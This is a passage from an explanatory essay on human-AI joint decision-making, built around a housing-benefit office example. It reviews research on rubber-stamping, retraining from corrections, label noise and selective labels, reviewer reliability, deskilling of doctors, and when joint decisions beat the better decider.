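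This gives organisations a reason to involve a person just enough to avoid the rules. SmarterArticles cites the researcher Ben Wagner, who in 2019 used the term *quasi-automation* for the use of people as a "basic rubber-stamping mechanism". He warned that rules for purely automated decisions do not apply once a person rubber-stamps them. The guidelines against fabricated involvement are meant to stop this, but the applicant usually cannot tell whether it has happened. Her letter may name a caseworker who, according to the office's own records, spent eight seconds on her file.

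California's Act has a similar weakness, because an employer can avoid the duty to corroborate a score by saying that it considered the score but did not rely on it "primarily". Colorado also drops its protections if the output made no real difference, but its presumption makes the organisation produce the evidence. The presumption would help the warehouse worker most if the caseworker left no record of his reasoning.

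Lawmakers could give people rights whenever AI is used in a decision, however much a person was involved. Article 86 of the EU AI Act does this for explanations. It would entitle an applicant refused by a caseworker who used an AI model to learn what part the model had played, even if the caseworker had studied her file for an hour. She would still need another right to get the refusal changed.

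## What the system learns from being corrected

When the caseworker changes the decision in the warehouse worker's case from a refusal to "grant", he corrects her file but not the model. His correction helps the next tenant whose employer cuts their hours only if someone uses it to update the system.

### What the office can change

| What changes | Example | Which later decisions it affects |
|---|---|---|
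| One case | The caseworker signs "grant" | None |
| A rule or threshold | The office sends every file with an old income record to a caseworker | Those that the rule covers |
| A memory of past cases | A language model sees her case when it decides a similar one | Those that resemble hers |
| The model | The developer retrains it on a year of corrections | Possibly all of them |

Tsiakas and Murray-Rust note a similar difference between systems that give explanations. In some, a user can ask many questions without changing the model's behaviour. In others, the user's feedback adjusts the model until it behaves as the user wants.

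### From a correction to a new model

*Agent-in-the-Loop* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the full process from correction to release in a pilot at Airbnb. Forty customer-support workers handled more than 5,000 cases with a system that retrieved documents and drafted replies. In each case, the worker compared two drafts, recorded whether they had used one and why, rated the retrieved documents, and named any that were missing.

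A human reviewer and a language model then looked for conflicts between these notes and what the worker had told the customer. Automatic filters removed 14.3 per cent of the examples before the developers retrained the retrieval models, and 34.5 per cent before they retrained the model that writes the drafts. The developers tested the new models on later cases and put them into service. A round of updates now took weeks instead of three months.

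After retraining, the system's first 75 results included 70.8 per cent of the relevant documents, up from 63.4 per cent. Of its top eight results, 41.0 per cent were relevant, up from 35.7 per cent. Workers also used its drafts somewhat more often. But when the developers retrained it on notes that people had made afterwards, in the old way, they still got about half of the first gain and 70 per cent of the second. The test cases also came from the new process, which may have favoured the models trained on it.

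A complaint can contain much less information than these notes. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for NVIDIA's employees that received 495 "thumbs down" ratings in three months. The developers traced about 5 per cent of these to questions that the system had sent to the wrong component, such as a question about vacation days in Canada that went to the component for public holidays. Another 3 per cent came from questions that the system had reworded badly, and the remaining 91.5 per cent had other causes. A language model flagged 140 questions as sent to the wrong component, but only 32 of them had been.

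The retrained router was a tenth of the size and much faster, and its accuracy stayed at 96 per cent. Accuracy at rewording rose from 73.8 to 77.5 per cent, but this was measured on artificial questions that another model had generated from four real mistakes. The study therefore shows that feedback helped make the system smaller and faster, but provides only weak evidence that it improved the answers.

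### Corrections, ratings and new facts

A correction gives the developer an answer to train on. A rating of "wrong" does the same if the only possible answers are "grant" and "refuse". But if the model has proposed a monthly payment of £310, the rating rules out only that figure.

A new fact is different, because the model may have been right about the facts it had. When the caseworker entered the warehouse worker's wage slips, the model switched to "grant". If the developer's records pair that "grant" with her old income, retraining will teach the model that people above the income limit qualify. If they pair it with her new income, the model's reasoning has no mistake to correct. The problem was that the tax record was out of date, and a rule about old records would fix that better than retraining would.

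Ratings can also reward the wrong quality. When Airbnb's developers trained the drafting model on the replies that workers clearly preferred, its helpfulness score rose from 0.694 to 0.766, but its citations matched the workers' own less closely. When they trained it only on preferred replies that workers had also used, the citation match rose above its starting point, and helpfulness rose less, to 0.718.

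The best time to ask for feedback depends on the question. Reviewers agreed with 76.5 per cent of the notes about missing documents that workers made during the conversation, and with 63.9 per cent of those made afterwards. For the other kinds of feedback, the delay made little difference. A housing office could therefore ask the caseworker which fact was missing while he still has the file open, and ask for the other feedback later.

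### Why an override is not a true label

In training data, a label is the answer the developer treats as correct. The first caseworker in the earlier example overrode 80 recommendations and was wrong in 50 of them. If the developer uses all 80 overrides as labels, the model receives 30 corrections and 50 new errors.

Errors do more damage when caseworkers all make the same one. If they make occasional slips on similar files, most of the labels are still right and the model can learn the right answer from the majority. But if they all grant every application with an employer's letter attached, for example, the model learns that mistake as a rule and may apply it to files that no caseworker sees.

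Even scattered errors can harm individuals. Nagaraj, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Regretful Decisions under Label Noise* that models trained on unreliable labels can perform well across a population while subjecting individuals to a "lottery of mistakes", which an office would miss if it looked only at overall accuracy.

### Storing past decisions as examples

A system that stores past cases can learn from corrections without being retrained. When a new application arrives, the system retrieves similar cases and gives them to a language model along with the written rules. A correction or a mistake can then affect the next decision within minutes.

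Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, tested how past decisions affect the way models judge borderline requests for refunds, repairs and insurance payments. They showed the models each request with three near-copies and changed only the decisions recorded for those copies. Switching these from "deny" to "approve" raised one model's approval rate by 39 percentage points. Warning the model that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 22 points. When a keyword search selected the past cases from a store, reversing every stored decision still changed this model's approval rate by 25 points.

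The researchers detected no such shift in the largest Claude and GPT models they tested. However, their agreement with human reviewers' answers was about 20 and 15 points lower when the models were given correctly decided past cases than when they were given none.

The facts of the past cases may explain part of this. When the researchers showed past cases that deserved approval but left out the decisions, all six Claude and GPT models became less likely to approve the new request. A shower that runs cold after ten minutes can look like a minor inconvenience next to a holiday flat with no water. Yao and colleagues chose close calls, so past cases should matter less when the rules give a clear answer.

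### Agreement that comes from deference

The same caseworker accepted 920 recommendations, 70 of which were wrong. If the office counts every accepted recommendation as correct, the model appears to be 92 per cent accurate when its true accuracy is 90 per cent. With a caseworker who accepted everything, it would appear to be 100 per cent accurate. Retraining the model on this caseworker's approvals would treat those 70 mistakes as correct answers, and could raise its confidence enough that it sends him fewer files.

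Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, measured how often people miss such mistakes. They asked 2,784 online workers to check emissions figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. The workers caught 82 per cent of the figures with wrong digits, but only 31 per cent of the errors that they had to apply the task's rules to recognise. Workers who had to type in a correction whenever they rejected a figure let more errors through, but they also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy hardly changed. An office that demands extra work for each correction may therefore record fewer objections even if the model has not improved.

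A second reviewer can still leave many errors uncaught. If two people each have a 31 per cent chance of catching an error, and their chances are independent, both will miss it about 48 per cent of the time. The missed errors would then enter the training data with two approvals. Beck and colleagues warn that agreement can overstate quality when all the reviewers have seen the same suggestion.

### The applicants the office refused

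The housing office has the selective labels problem that complicates research on bail. If it checks once a year the incomes of the tenants it pays, it discovers some of its wrong grants. But it closes the files of refused applicants, so it discovers a wrong refusal only if the applicant appeals. A model retrained on these results could learn to be stricter but would have few examples from which to learn to be more generous.

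*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes an outcome that exists but stays hidden from one that never happens. The office could still find out whether the warehouse worker's income was below the limit. But once it has refused her the benefit, nobody can observe whether she would have kept her home with it.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* that retraining only on accepted cases can go badly wrong. In a housing version of their example, every applicant qualifies, but only one in ten works regular hours. The model has a single weight, which must be zero or positive. The higher the weight, the more the model favours applicants with regular hours and the lower it scores everyone else. With full information, the best permitted weight is zero, which treats both groups alike. But with any positive weight, the office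 accepts only people with regular hours. All these acceptances turn out to be correct, so retraining pushes the weight to its maximum, and the office keeps refusing the other nine-tenths of applicants, who also qualify.

Their remedy is to set a range for each refused applicant's chance of qualifying and train the model against the worst case within that range. If the true chance lies inside the range, the resulting model can differ only by a limited amount from one trained on full information. In simulated lending, the two models were close.

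The missing outcomes are harder to fill in if the decision-maker saw information the model lacks, as *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) points out. The caseworker may grant benefits to some tenants with high recorded incomes because their wage slips show a recent drop in pay. The outcomes for these tenants reveal little about refused tenants with the same recorded income but no such wage slips.

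Lenders have tried the more direct method of making loans without scoring the applicants. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes a company that made 1,967 such loans. These borrowers defaulted 1.7 times as often as those it had accepted in the normal way. The company learned whether people it would usually reject repaid their loans, but it had to bear the losses. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, 2024) found that guessing how rejected applicants would have repaid improved the scoring model only modestly. Correcting the model's evaluation for the missing applicants was more useful, and increased estimated profit by about 8 per cent when the lender used it to decide how many people to accept.

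A housing office could fully investigate a random sample of refused applicants instead of paying benefits at random, because whether they qualified is a hidden fact. For outcomes that never came about, it would have to rely on judgment. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) uses experts' guesses for neurological patients whose treatment made it impossible to observe whether they would have recovered. It evaluates these patients separately from those with a known outcome.

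### Getting more reliable labels

The office also needs to check the recommendations that its caseworkers accepted. An independent reviewer could decide a random tenth of those 920 cases again. She should not see the recommendation or the first caseworker's decision. She would expect to find about seven errors, and multiplying by ten would give an estimate close to the true figure of 70.

Reviewers make mistakes too, and experts are expensive. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) describes a method in which ordinary reviewers check a random sample and an expert settles only part of it. The expert's answers show how far to correct the rest. In tests on artificial and partly artificial data, the resulting estimates had 10 to 17 per cent less error than estimates based on the expert's answers alone. The method requires the office to know each file's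 chance of selection, so the office could not use whichever files happened to reach a reviewer.

Another remedy is to give more weight to reliable people. Bary, Godelaine and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Resources for On-the-Fly Label Estimation with Multiple Unknown Medical Experts*, do this without knowing any of the right answers. They infer how often each person is right from the pattern of everyone's answers. If someone has answered *t* cases and probably got *s* of them right, their trust score is

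(*s* + 1) / (*t* + 2).

A caseworker who was right 17 times out of 18 scores 0.9, and one who was right 5 times out of 8 scores 0.6. Suppose the first says "grant" and two with scores of 0.6 say "refuse". The support for "grant" is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144, and for "refuse" it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The chance that "grant" is right is therefore 0.144 / (0.144 + 0.036), or 80 per cent, although two of the three caseworkers said "refuse".

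The system collects answers from more people until its confidence is high enough. On a set of tweets about the weather, it reached 88 per cent accuracy with an average of six people per tweet, while a version that used a fixed number needed twelve. The people were online workers, and the researchers have not yet tested the method with practising doctors.

The calculation assumes that people make their mistakes independently. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) tested what happens when a group of AI agents shares the same errors. A standard method for inferring reliability ranked the weakest group first because its members agreed with one another. Caseworkers who copy the model's recommendation would also agree, so the office should estimate their reliability from answers they gave before seeing the recommendation.

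Agreement between experts is more informative when they have not seen an algorithm's recommendation. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, used 46,544 calls to a child-welfare hotline from before the county had a risk model. They trained a model on staff decisions for the kinds of case staff judged consistently, and on observed outcomes for the rest. A model trained only to predict whether authorities would remove a child from home gave low priority to families who needed other help. The combined model ranked more of these families highly and predicted removals about as well.

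Consistent experts can still be wrong. In a simulation of emergency care, the researchers made every expert pass over all women. Given one patient who needed priority and one who did not, the combined model then ranked them correctly only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained on outcomes alone.

### Whose feedback counts

People who give feedback may strongly influence everyone else's decisions. NVIDIA's assistant collected 1,224 ratings, about one for every twenty questions if traffic stayed steady. The developers then built all 5,000 examples in the rewording dataset around four mistakes.

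Suppose the housing office wrongly refuses 100 tenants in each of two districts. In the first, advisers help 40 tenants appeal successfully, while in the second only four tenants succeed. A model retrained on these appeals gets ten times as many corrections from the first district. This is the "reporting inequality" that worried Amsterdam's civil servants, and reviewing a random sample of refusals from both districts would reduce it.

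Some people may also try to game the system. Valdrighi and colleagues point out that loan applicants may change the details a model uses without becoming more likely to repay. If tenants hear that an employer's letter often reverses a refusal, more of them will send one, even if it proves nothing. If caseworkers accept these letters, their corrections will train the model to accept them too. The office can guard against this by checking the evidence before it uses a correction for training.

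*Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) describes a way to adjust trust in AI evaluators, which may be biased or hostile, according to how far each one's scores deviate. In an office, a rule that penalised deviation from the majority would also penalise a caseworker who was the only one to notice a real fault.

### Learning without losing control

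Akata and colleagues see an "inherent tension" between a system's ability to adapt and its safety and reliability. They call for limits on what a system can learn, and for records that let people trace why it made a particular decision at a particular time. The housing office could bar the model from refusing anyone for a reason not in the benefit rules, whatever patterns appear in the corrections. It would also have to keep each version of the model. If the warehouse worker appeals in June against a refusal from April, the reviewer needs the April version.

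Retraining can also damage what worked before. Airbnb's developers got better retrieval results on both old and recent cases by training on a mix of old and new examples than by training on new ones alone. Shukla and colleagues recommend releasing a new model to a small group first and being ready to restore the old one. The housing office could also test each new version on a fixed set of old applications with independently established answers. A version that gets more of them right overall may still refuse some tenants the previous version would have correctly accepted.

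These precautions take time, and until the new version is ready, the old model keeps making the mistake that caseworkers found. In the meantime, a rule that sends files with old income records to a caseworker can protect the affected tenants.

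## What people learn from the system, and learning on both sides

While the developer retrains the model, the caseworker may change too. After a year of using the model, he may judge applications better, or he may have stopped reading wage slips because the recommendation is usually right. The standard definition of hybrid intelligence requires both the person and the system to improve.

### Three things a caseworker can learn

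The caseworker can learn about the task itself. He might learn from the warehouse worker's application to check the date of every income figure, which would help him even when he decides a file without a recommendation. He can also learn the model's strengths and weaknesses, for example that it is nearly always right about pensioners and often wrong about people with irregular hours.

Knowing when to rely on the model is harder, because it also depends on how good he is himself. Here are three invented kinds of file:

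| Kind of file | Model is right | Caseworker is right | Better answer to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 95% | 80% | The model's |
| Recent pay cut, wage slips attached | 60% | 85% | His own |
| Self-employed, complicated accounts | 60% | 50% | The model's |

The model is equally weak on pay cuts and on self-employment, but the caseworker should override it only on pay cuts, because he is also weak on self-employment. If he knew the model's weaknesses but not his own, he would override it on self-employed applicants too and misjudge them.

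All three kinds of learning are easier with outcome feedback, or finding out the right answer after a decision. Without it, the caseworker can see that he and the model disagree, but not which of them is wrong. He cannot tell whether his own rules of thumb work, where the model fails, or which of them is more often right on a given kind of file.

The housing office gives its caseworkers poor feedback, because it discovers wrong grants only months later and never discovers many wrong refusals. Caseworkers could therefore learn to be too strict, as could a model retrained on these outcomes. If the office reviews a random sample of refusals to get better training data, it could also send the results to the caseworkers.

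### What most experiments leave out

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, examined how much opportunity participants had to learn in the 74 studies from a meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024). That meta-analysis had found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. For each of the studies' 370 results, Berger, Burton and colleagues recorded features such as practice rounds, the number of decisions and whether participants found out the right answers.

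In the typical study, participants made about 30 decisions in a single session, with no practice and no outcome feedback. If an AI system is wrong 10 per cent of the time, each participant will see about three of its mistakes and may not recognise any of them. Only ten of the 74 studies gave some participants outcome feedback, and only three of those ten reported how people's use of the AI changed during the session.

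Berger and colleagues then compared results with and without feedback. They used Hedges' *g*, which here measures the gap between the joint performance and that of the better party alone, in standard deviations. A positive number means the person and the AI did better together. The brackets show the range that, according to the analysis, has a 95 per cent probability of containing the true value.

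| | No outcome feedback | Outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All results | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | +0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Results where the AI explained its output | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | +0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Across all results, feedback was associated with better joint performance, but the estimated difference was 0.34 and the true difference could be zero. When the AI also gave explanations, the estimated difference was larger (0.60) and the evidence for it was stronger. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

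Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can check them against outcomes. In the housing office, the screen might show a high income in the tax record as the reason for a refusal. If the caseworker later learns that many such refusals were wrong and relied on old tax records, he knows which explanations to distrust. Without that feedback, the explanation may only make a wrong refusal more convincing.

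The comparison can't show that feedback caused the better results, because none of the 74 studies gave feedback to a random half of its participants. The studies that offered feedback may, for instance, have chosen tasks on which people and AI were more evenly matched. Berger and colleagues checked for such explanations by adding other study features to the analysis one at a time, and the effects kept the same direction in all 12 versions. Combinations of features, or differences that nobody recorded, could still explain the results. The most encouraging figure, for feedback with explanations, is based on 24 results from four studies.

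The analysis could also understate the benefit, because most studies reported average performance over the whole session, which mixes early decisions with those made after people had a chance to learn. In three datasets that recorded every decision, participants learned to follow an AI that performed better than they did, but only when they had informative signals to learn from.

All 370 results come from laboratory or online experiments, and nearly all the experiments that provided feedback did so after every decision. A caseworker who waits months for feedback on a decision would probably learn much less.

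### Patterns for learning on both sides

The caseworker and the model can both learn only if the way they exchange information allows it. Wiethof's dissertation *Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (2022) includes a review, first published with Bittner in 2021, of designs meant to support such learning. They found 2,098 publications in three databases and kept 33 that dealt with learning by both the person and the computer. They sorted these into three patterns, decision support, exploration and integration, and divided decision support into three variants.

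| Pattern | Publications | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision support by assimilation | 5 | The person decides first, sees the computer's prediction, and adjusts one or the other | Reviewing loan applications with an accuracy rate next to each prediction |
| Decision support by exploitation | 12 | The computer supplies an analysis, which the person uses and also checks or extends | Sales staff turn an analysis of customer data into their next steps |
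| Decision support by explanation | 8 | The computer gives reasons, and the person responds with corrections or reasons | A program that sorts texts explains its choices, and the user explains what is wrong with them |
| Exploration | 4 | The computer also shows results it is unsure about and learns from the person's reaction | A database returns some unexpected records to see whether the user wants them |
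| Integration | 4 | The system merges what both know into one result | A formula combines human and machine predictions of which start-ups will succeed |

These patterns suit different parts of the office's work. Exploration could help a caseworker search old files, because an irrelevant result wastes only a few seconds of his time. Varying the recommendations to see how he reacts would be much harder to defend, since a tenant might lose her benefit as part of the experiment. Integration can produce good results without either side learning, because a fixed formula can combine two predictions.

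The review also collected ways of measuring learning, but many of them measure something other than learning. Several studies counted how often people adopted the computer's output, or measured how far their decisions were from it. But a caseworker who adopts more recommendations than he did last year may have learned that they are good, or may have stopped checking them. Schneider and Handali suggest counting the mistakes a person identifies, which comes closer to measuring skill. Wiethof and Bittner found no widely accepted set of measures and called for one.

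Wiethof later developed the idea that experts could correct the system and novices could then learn from its output. An experienced caseworker could pass on what he knows to a new colleague he never meets. He would also pass on his mistakes, which the new colleague would be less able to spot.

### Teaching a robot about earthquakes

In *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning*, Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues (2022) tested two patterns in more detail. They use "co-learning" to mean partners adapting to each other and learning together over time. In a simple computer game, participants worked with a robot to search buildings for earthquake victims and bring them to a command post. The two depended on each other because only the robot could inspect buildings and clear rubble, and only the human player could treat the wounded.

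The "robot" was a researcher in another room who followed a strict set of rules, a method known as Wizard of Oz. This let the team study how people would work with a more capable machine than the team could build. None of the participants questioned whether the robot was real.

Halfway through the first round, a second earthquake struck. The participants knew that they had to inspect nearby buildings again, but the robot's rules did not include this, so it carried on as if nothing had happened. Sixteen of the 31 participants whose results counted then went through two exercises before the next round:

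- In the situation report, they asked the robot why it had acted as it did, and it showed the goals and beliefs behind the action.
- In the knowledge rule, they completed a sentence beginning "if an earthquake hits", and the robot showed how the new rule would change its behaviour.

The other 15 went straight to the second round.

The exercises improved people's understanding of the robot. After the second round, all 16 participants who had done them could correctly explain what the robot did after the earthquake, compared with six of the 15 who had not. Thirteen of the 16 had also written a correct rule.

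Their teams did not perform better, though. Both groups were faster and saved more victims in the second round. The group without the exercises improved its rescue score more (from 6.70 to 8.05, compared with 7.27 to 7.95), although it started lower, probably by chance. Schoonderwoerd and colleagues suggest that the missing rule was too small a part of the task to affect the result much, and that many participants treated the robot as a tool to supervise rather than a partner.

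The experiment's design may matter even more, because in the second round the robot went straight to the damaged buildings in both groups, whatever rule the participant had written and even if they had written none. The experiment could therefore test whether the exercises taught people about the robot, but not whether teaching the robot made the team better. Nine participants who had done the exercises said the robot had improved, compared with two in the other group, although it behaved the same way for everyone. A caseworker could similarly come to think his corrections had improved a model that no one had retrained.

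### Measuring effects over repeated use

A single test cannot show whether people get better or worse as they get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 had dealt with such changes. They define four effects that a trial could measure. Suppose the housing office randomly divides its caseworkers into four groups and compares their accuracy in week 20:

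| Group | Correct decisions in week 20 |
|---|---|
| Has never had the model | 80% |
| Gets the model for the first time this week | 86% |
| Has had the model every week | 83% |
| Had the model every week until now, but works without it this week | 76% |

The *immediate effect* is the gain from using the model for the first time, 86 − 80 = 6 points. The *habituation effect* is the change from having used it before, 83 − 86 = −3 points. Their sum is the *global effect*, 83 − 80 = 3 points. The *skilling effect* compares caseworkers who have just lost the model with those who never had it, 76 − 80 = −4 points. The negative value means that the caseworkers who lost the model have also lost some of their own skill, which researchers call deskilling.

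A trial that compared only caseworkers who always had the model with those who never had it would show a gain of three points. It would miss that the benefit had halved since the first use and that the caseworkers now did worse without the model. The habituation effect doesn't show why the benefit shrank. People may have begun to accept all of the model's advice or to ignore all of it, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviews as well. If the model did harm at first and helped later, the office could let caseworkers practise on old files before they used it on current ones.

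The researchers propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to measure all four effects. Some people always have the system, some never have it, some start using it at different times, and some stop at different times. Many trials instead randomize whether each case comes with a recommendation. The same person then handles both kinds of case, and what she learns from the aided ones may change how she decides the others. The bail trial in Dane County used this design, and its first analysis found no such carry-over, but the test may have been too weak to detect it.

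The proposed design needs many participants. A trial with five periods has ten schedules, so an office with six caseworkers could not assign someone to each one. Each comparison also uses only some of the participants, which makes the estimates less precise.

### Experts who learned from game programs

Go and chess provide the best evidence that people can gain skill from AI. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) used a strong Go program to rate more than 5.8 million moves made by professionals between 1950 and 2021. The quality of their decisions rose significantly after programs surpassed the best human players. Professionals also played previously unseen moves more often, and these moves were better than the new moves of earlier years. The study compares periods, so it cannot completely separate the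 effect of AI from other changes in how professionals train.

In *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tried to teach grandmasters specific ideas from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They searched its internal workings for concepts that seemed to be missing from human games. Four grandmasters solved puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's moves, and then solved new puzzles. All four improved, but the study shows only that such teaching can be feasible, because it had so few players and practice could also explain the improvement.

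Players have unusually good conditions for learning because they can return to the same position as often as they like, and a strong program immediately rates every move they try. A caseworker deciding who qualifies for housing benefit has no comparable program to check his decisions against.

### Doctors after the AI is switched off

The most widely discussed evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Detection software marks possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2025 study in which Budzyń and colleagues followed 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. The researchers compared 1,443 examinations done without AI, some in the three months before the centres introduced it and the rest in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer,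 fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent, a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This drop is large and matters to patients. But the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, so a change in the patients or the season could explain part of it.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

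| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more growths while the software was on. Some of that gain seemed to remain after the software was removed, but the remaining gain almost disappeared once the researchers accounted for which doctor had done each examination. Several doctors who had found fewer growths from the start did few examinations in the last phase, which raised the group's figure. The experienced doctors' results did not change significantly at any stage. The trial therefore found no lasting learning or deskilling.

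The trial was not precise enough to rule either out. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent after the AI phase, which is close in size to the Polish drop. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. The trial also had no group that never used AI, so the doctors' growing experience could have hidden a loss.

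The two studies also measured doctors' unaided work at different times. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade once the software is gone. They also mention an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when they had the software. Doctors who are used to waiting for the software to mark something may search less carefully when it is off.

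A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed doctors for three years and found no decline in their unaided work after AI was introduced. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster than before, and the others' progress did not change. An editorial on the study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, but three years of ordinary practice could also have improved the doctors' skills.

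One study has found a clear loss of unaided skill, and two others have not confirmed it. The housing office could check for a similar loss by regularly giving caseworkers some files without a recommendation. It should do this while they still use the model on the rest, since that is when the Polish doctors did worse.

### Has anyone measured learning on both sides?

No study appears to have measured a person and an AI system learning from each other while they made real decisions together. Airbnb's developers measured how much workers' feedback improved their models, but not whether the workers became better at their jobs. The Norwegian trial measured the doctors but used one version of the software throughout, so the software did not learn during the trial. In Go, programs learned from people and people later learned from programs, but the two did not choose moves together.

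Work designed around mutual learning has the same gap. Wiethof tested prototypes with customer-service staff, but the trials were short, used simulated customers or a simulated AI, and did not assess how well the system learned. Wang and Baiocchi's trial design requires the algorithm to stay the same throughout. Virtual robots have learned in real time while participants adapted to them, but this was in simulated rescue games.

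Measuring each side separately isn't enough, because what one side learns can make the other side's learning out of date. Suppose the caseworker has learned to override the model whenever a tenant's pay has recently changed. The developer then retrains the model on his corrections, and it becomes more accurate than he is on those files. If nobody tells him, his habit will now cause mistakes, even though it was right for the old model.

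A housing office could test for this if it kept the original model and randomly chose half its caseworkers to use the system for a year, updates included. Afterwards, it would give everyone old applications with known answers, some with the original model and some with the updated one. The results might look like this:

| Correct decisions | With the original model | With the updated model |
|---|---|---|
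| Caseworkers new to the system | 84% | 87% |
| Caseworkers who have used it for a year | 86% | 92% |

The update adds three points for caseworkers new to the system, and a year's experience with the original model adds two. Together they add eight points, three more than their sum, which would suggest that the caseworkers and the model had adapted to each other. If the experienced caseworkers did worse with the updated model than with the original, the update would have disrupted what they had learned. Testing the experienced caseworkers on more files, without recommendations, would show whether they had become better at judging applications themselves or only at using the model.

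## Whether joint decisions beat the better decider

Suppose the housing office runs this year-long test, and its experienced caseworkers get 92 per cent of the old applications right with the updated model. The city still would not know whether it needs both the caseworkers and the model, because the model alone might get 94 per cent right.

### Two baselines

Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, define complementarity in terms of loss, a measure of error. Let *H* be the average loss of the person working alone, *A* that of the AI alone, and *J* that of the two together on the same cases. The pair achieves complementarity if

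*J* < min(*H*, *A*).

Many studies use an easier standard, *J* < *H*, which researchers call augmentation and which requires only that people do better with the AI than alone. The office had augmentation without complementarity, because its caseworkers got 800 of 1,000 applications right alone and 830 with the model, while the model alone got 850 right.

Augmentation is the right standard if an official has to make every decision, because using the model alone is not an option. Hybrid intelligence needs the stricter standard, which is that joint decisions beat those of the better decider working alone.

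### Settling disagreements

A caseworker who always chooses between his own answer and the model's can't be right when both are wrong. If the model's 150 mistakes all fall on files that he also gets wrong, the best he can do is match the model's 850. If the two make their mistakes independently, the 1,000 files divide like this:

| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworker right | 680 | 120 |
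| Caseworker wrong | 170 | 30 |

He and the model now disagree on 290 files, and the model is right on 170 of them. If he settled every disagreement correctly, he would reach 970. To beat the model, he has to settle more than 170 correctly, or about 59 per cent. A joint result of 830 means he settled only 150 correctly, barely better than tossing a coin.

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, prove a general version of this. Assume that the final decision never departs from an answer on which the person and the AI agree. The pair then beats both of them exactly when two things are true:

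- When the person keeps his own answer against the AI's, he is right more often than wrong.
- When he switches to the AI's answer, the AI is right more often than wrong.

For a caseworker who can override the model, the first condition is the familiar requirement that his override precision exceed one half.

They then examined seven medical datasets in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's, and answered again. The difference is clear in two of them, one where radiologists assessed knee scans with a simulated AI system and one where endoscopists assessed bowel lesions with a real one.

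| | Knee scans | Bowel lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Kept own answer and was right | 202 | 954 |
| Kept own answer and was wrong | 238 | 251 |
| Switched to the AI's answer and was right | 46 | 827 |
| Switched to the AI's answer and was wrong | 21 | 540 |
| Accuracy of the clinicians alone | 76% | 77% |
| Accuracy of the AI alone | 80% | 73% |
| Accuracy together | 77% | 80% |

The radiologists were wrong in most of the cases where they rejected the AI's judgment, so they would have done better to follow it every time. The endoscopists were right in nearly four out of five such cases.

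Clinicians and the AI together were more accurate than either alone in three of the seven datasets. The clinicians alone were slightly more accurate than the AI in those three and less accurate in the other four. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI system discourages people from correcting it. But in all four datasets where the AI was more accurate, clinicians who disagreed with it kept their own answer at least twice as often as they switched. These counts suggest that the clinicians were willing to resist the AI but did so in the wrong cases. As with overrides in general, this is harder to avoid when the system is better.

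### Counting the same evidence twice

Two weak pieces of evidence can be strong together if they come from different sources. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI system each detect 70 per cent of cases and wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. A flag from either one, taken by itself, means a 6.5 per cent chance of disease. If both flag the same patient using different evidence, the chance is 83 per cent.

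The second flag adds much less if both flags rest on the same evidence. Suppose the housing caseworker reads a high income in the tax record, and the model estimates a high income from the same record. He feels more certain because the model agrees, even though it used the evidence he had already seen. Treating shared evidence as independent is called correlation neglect, and Amin and colleagues work out when it keeps a pair from deciding better than its better member.

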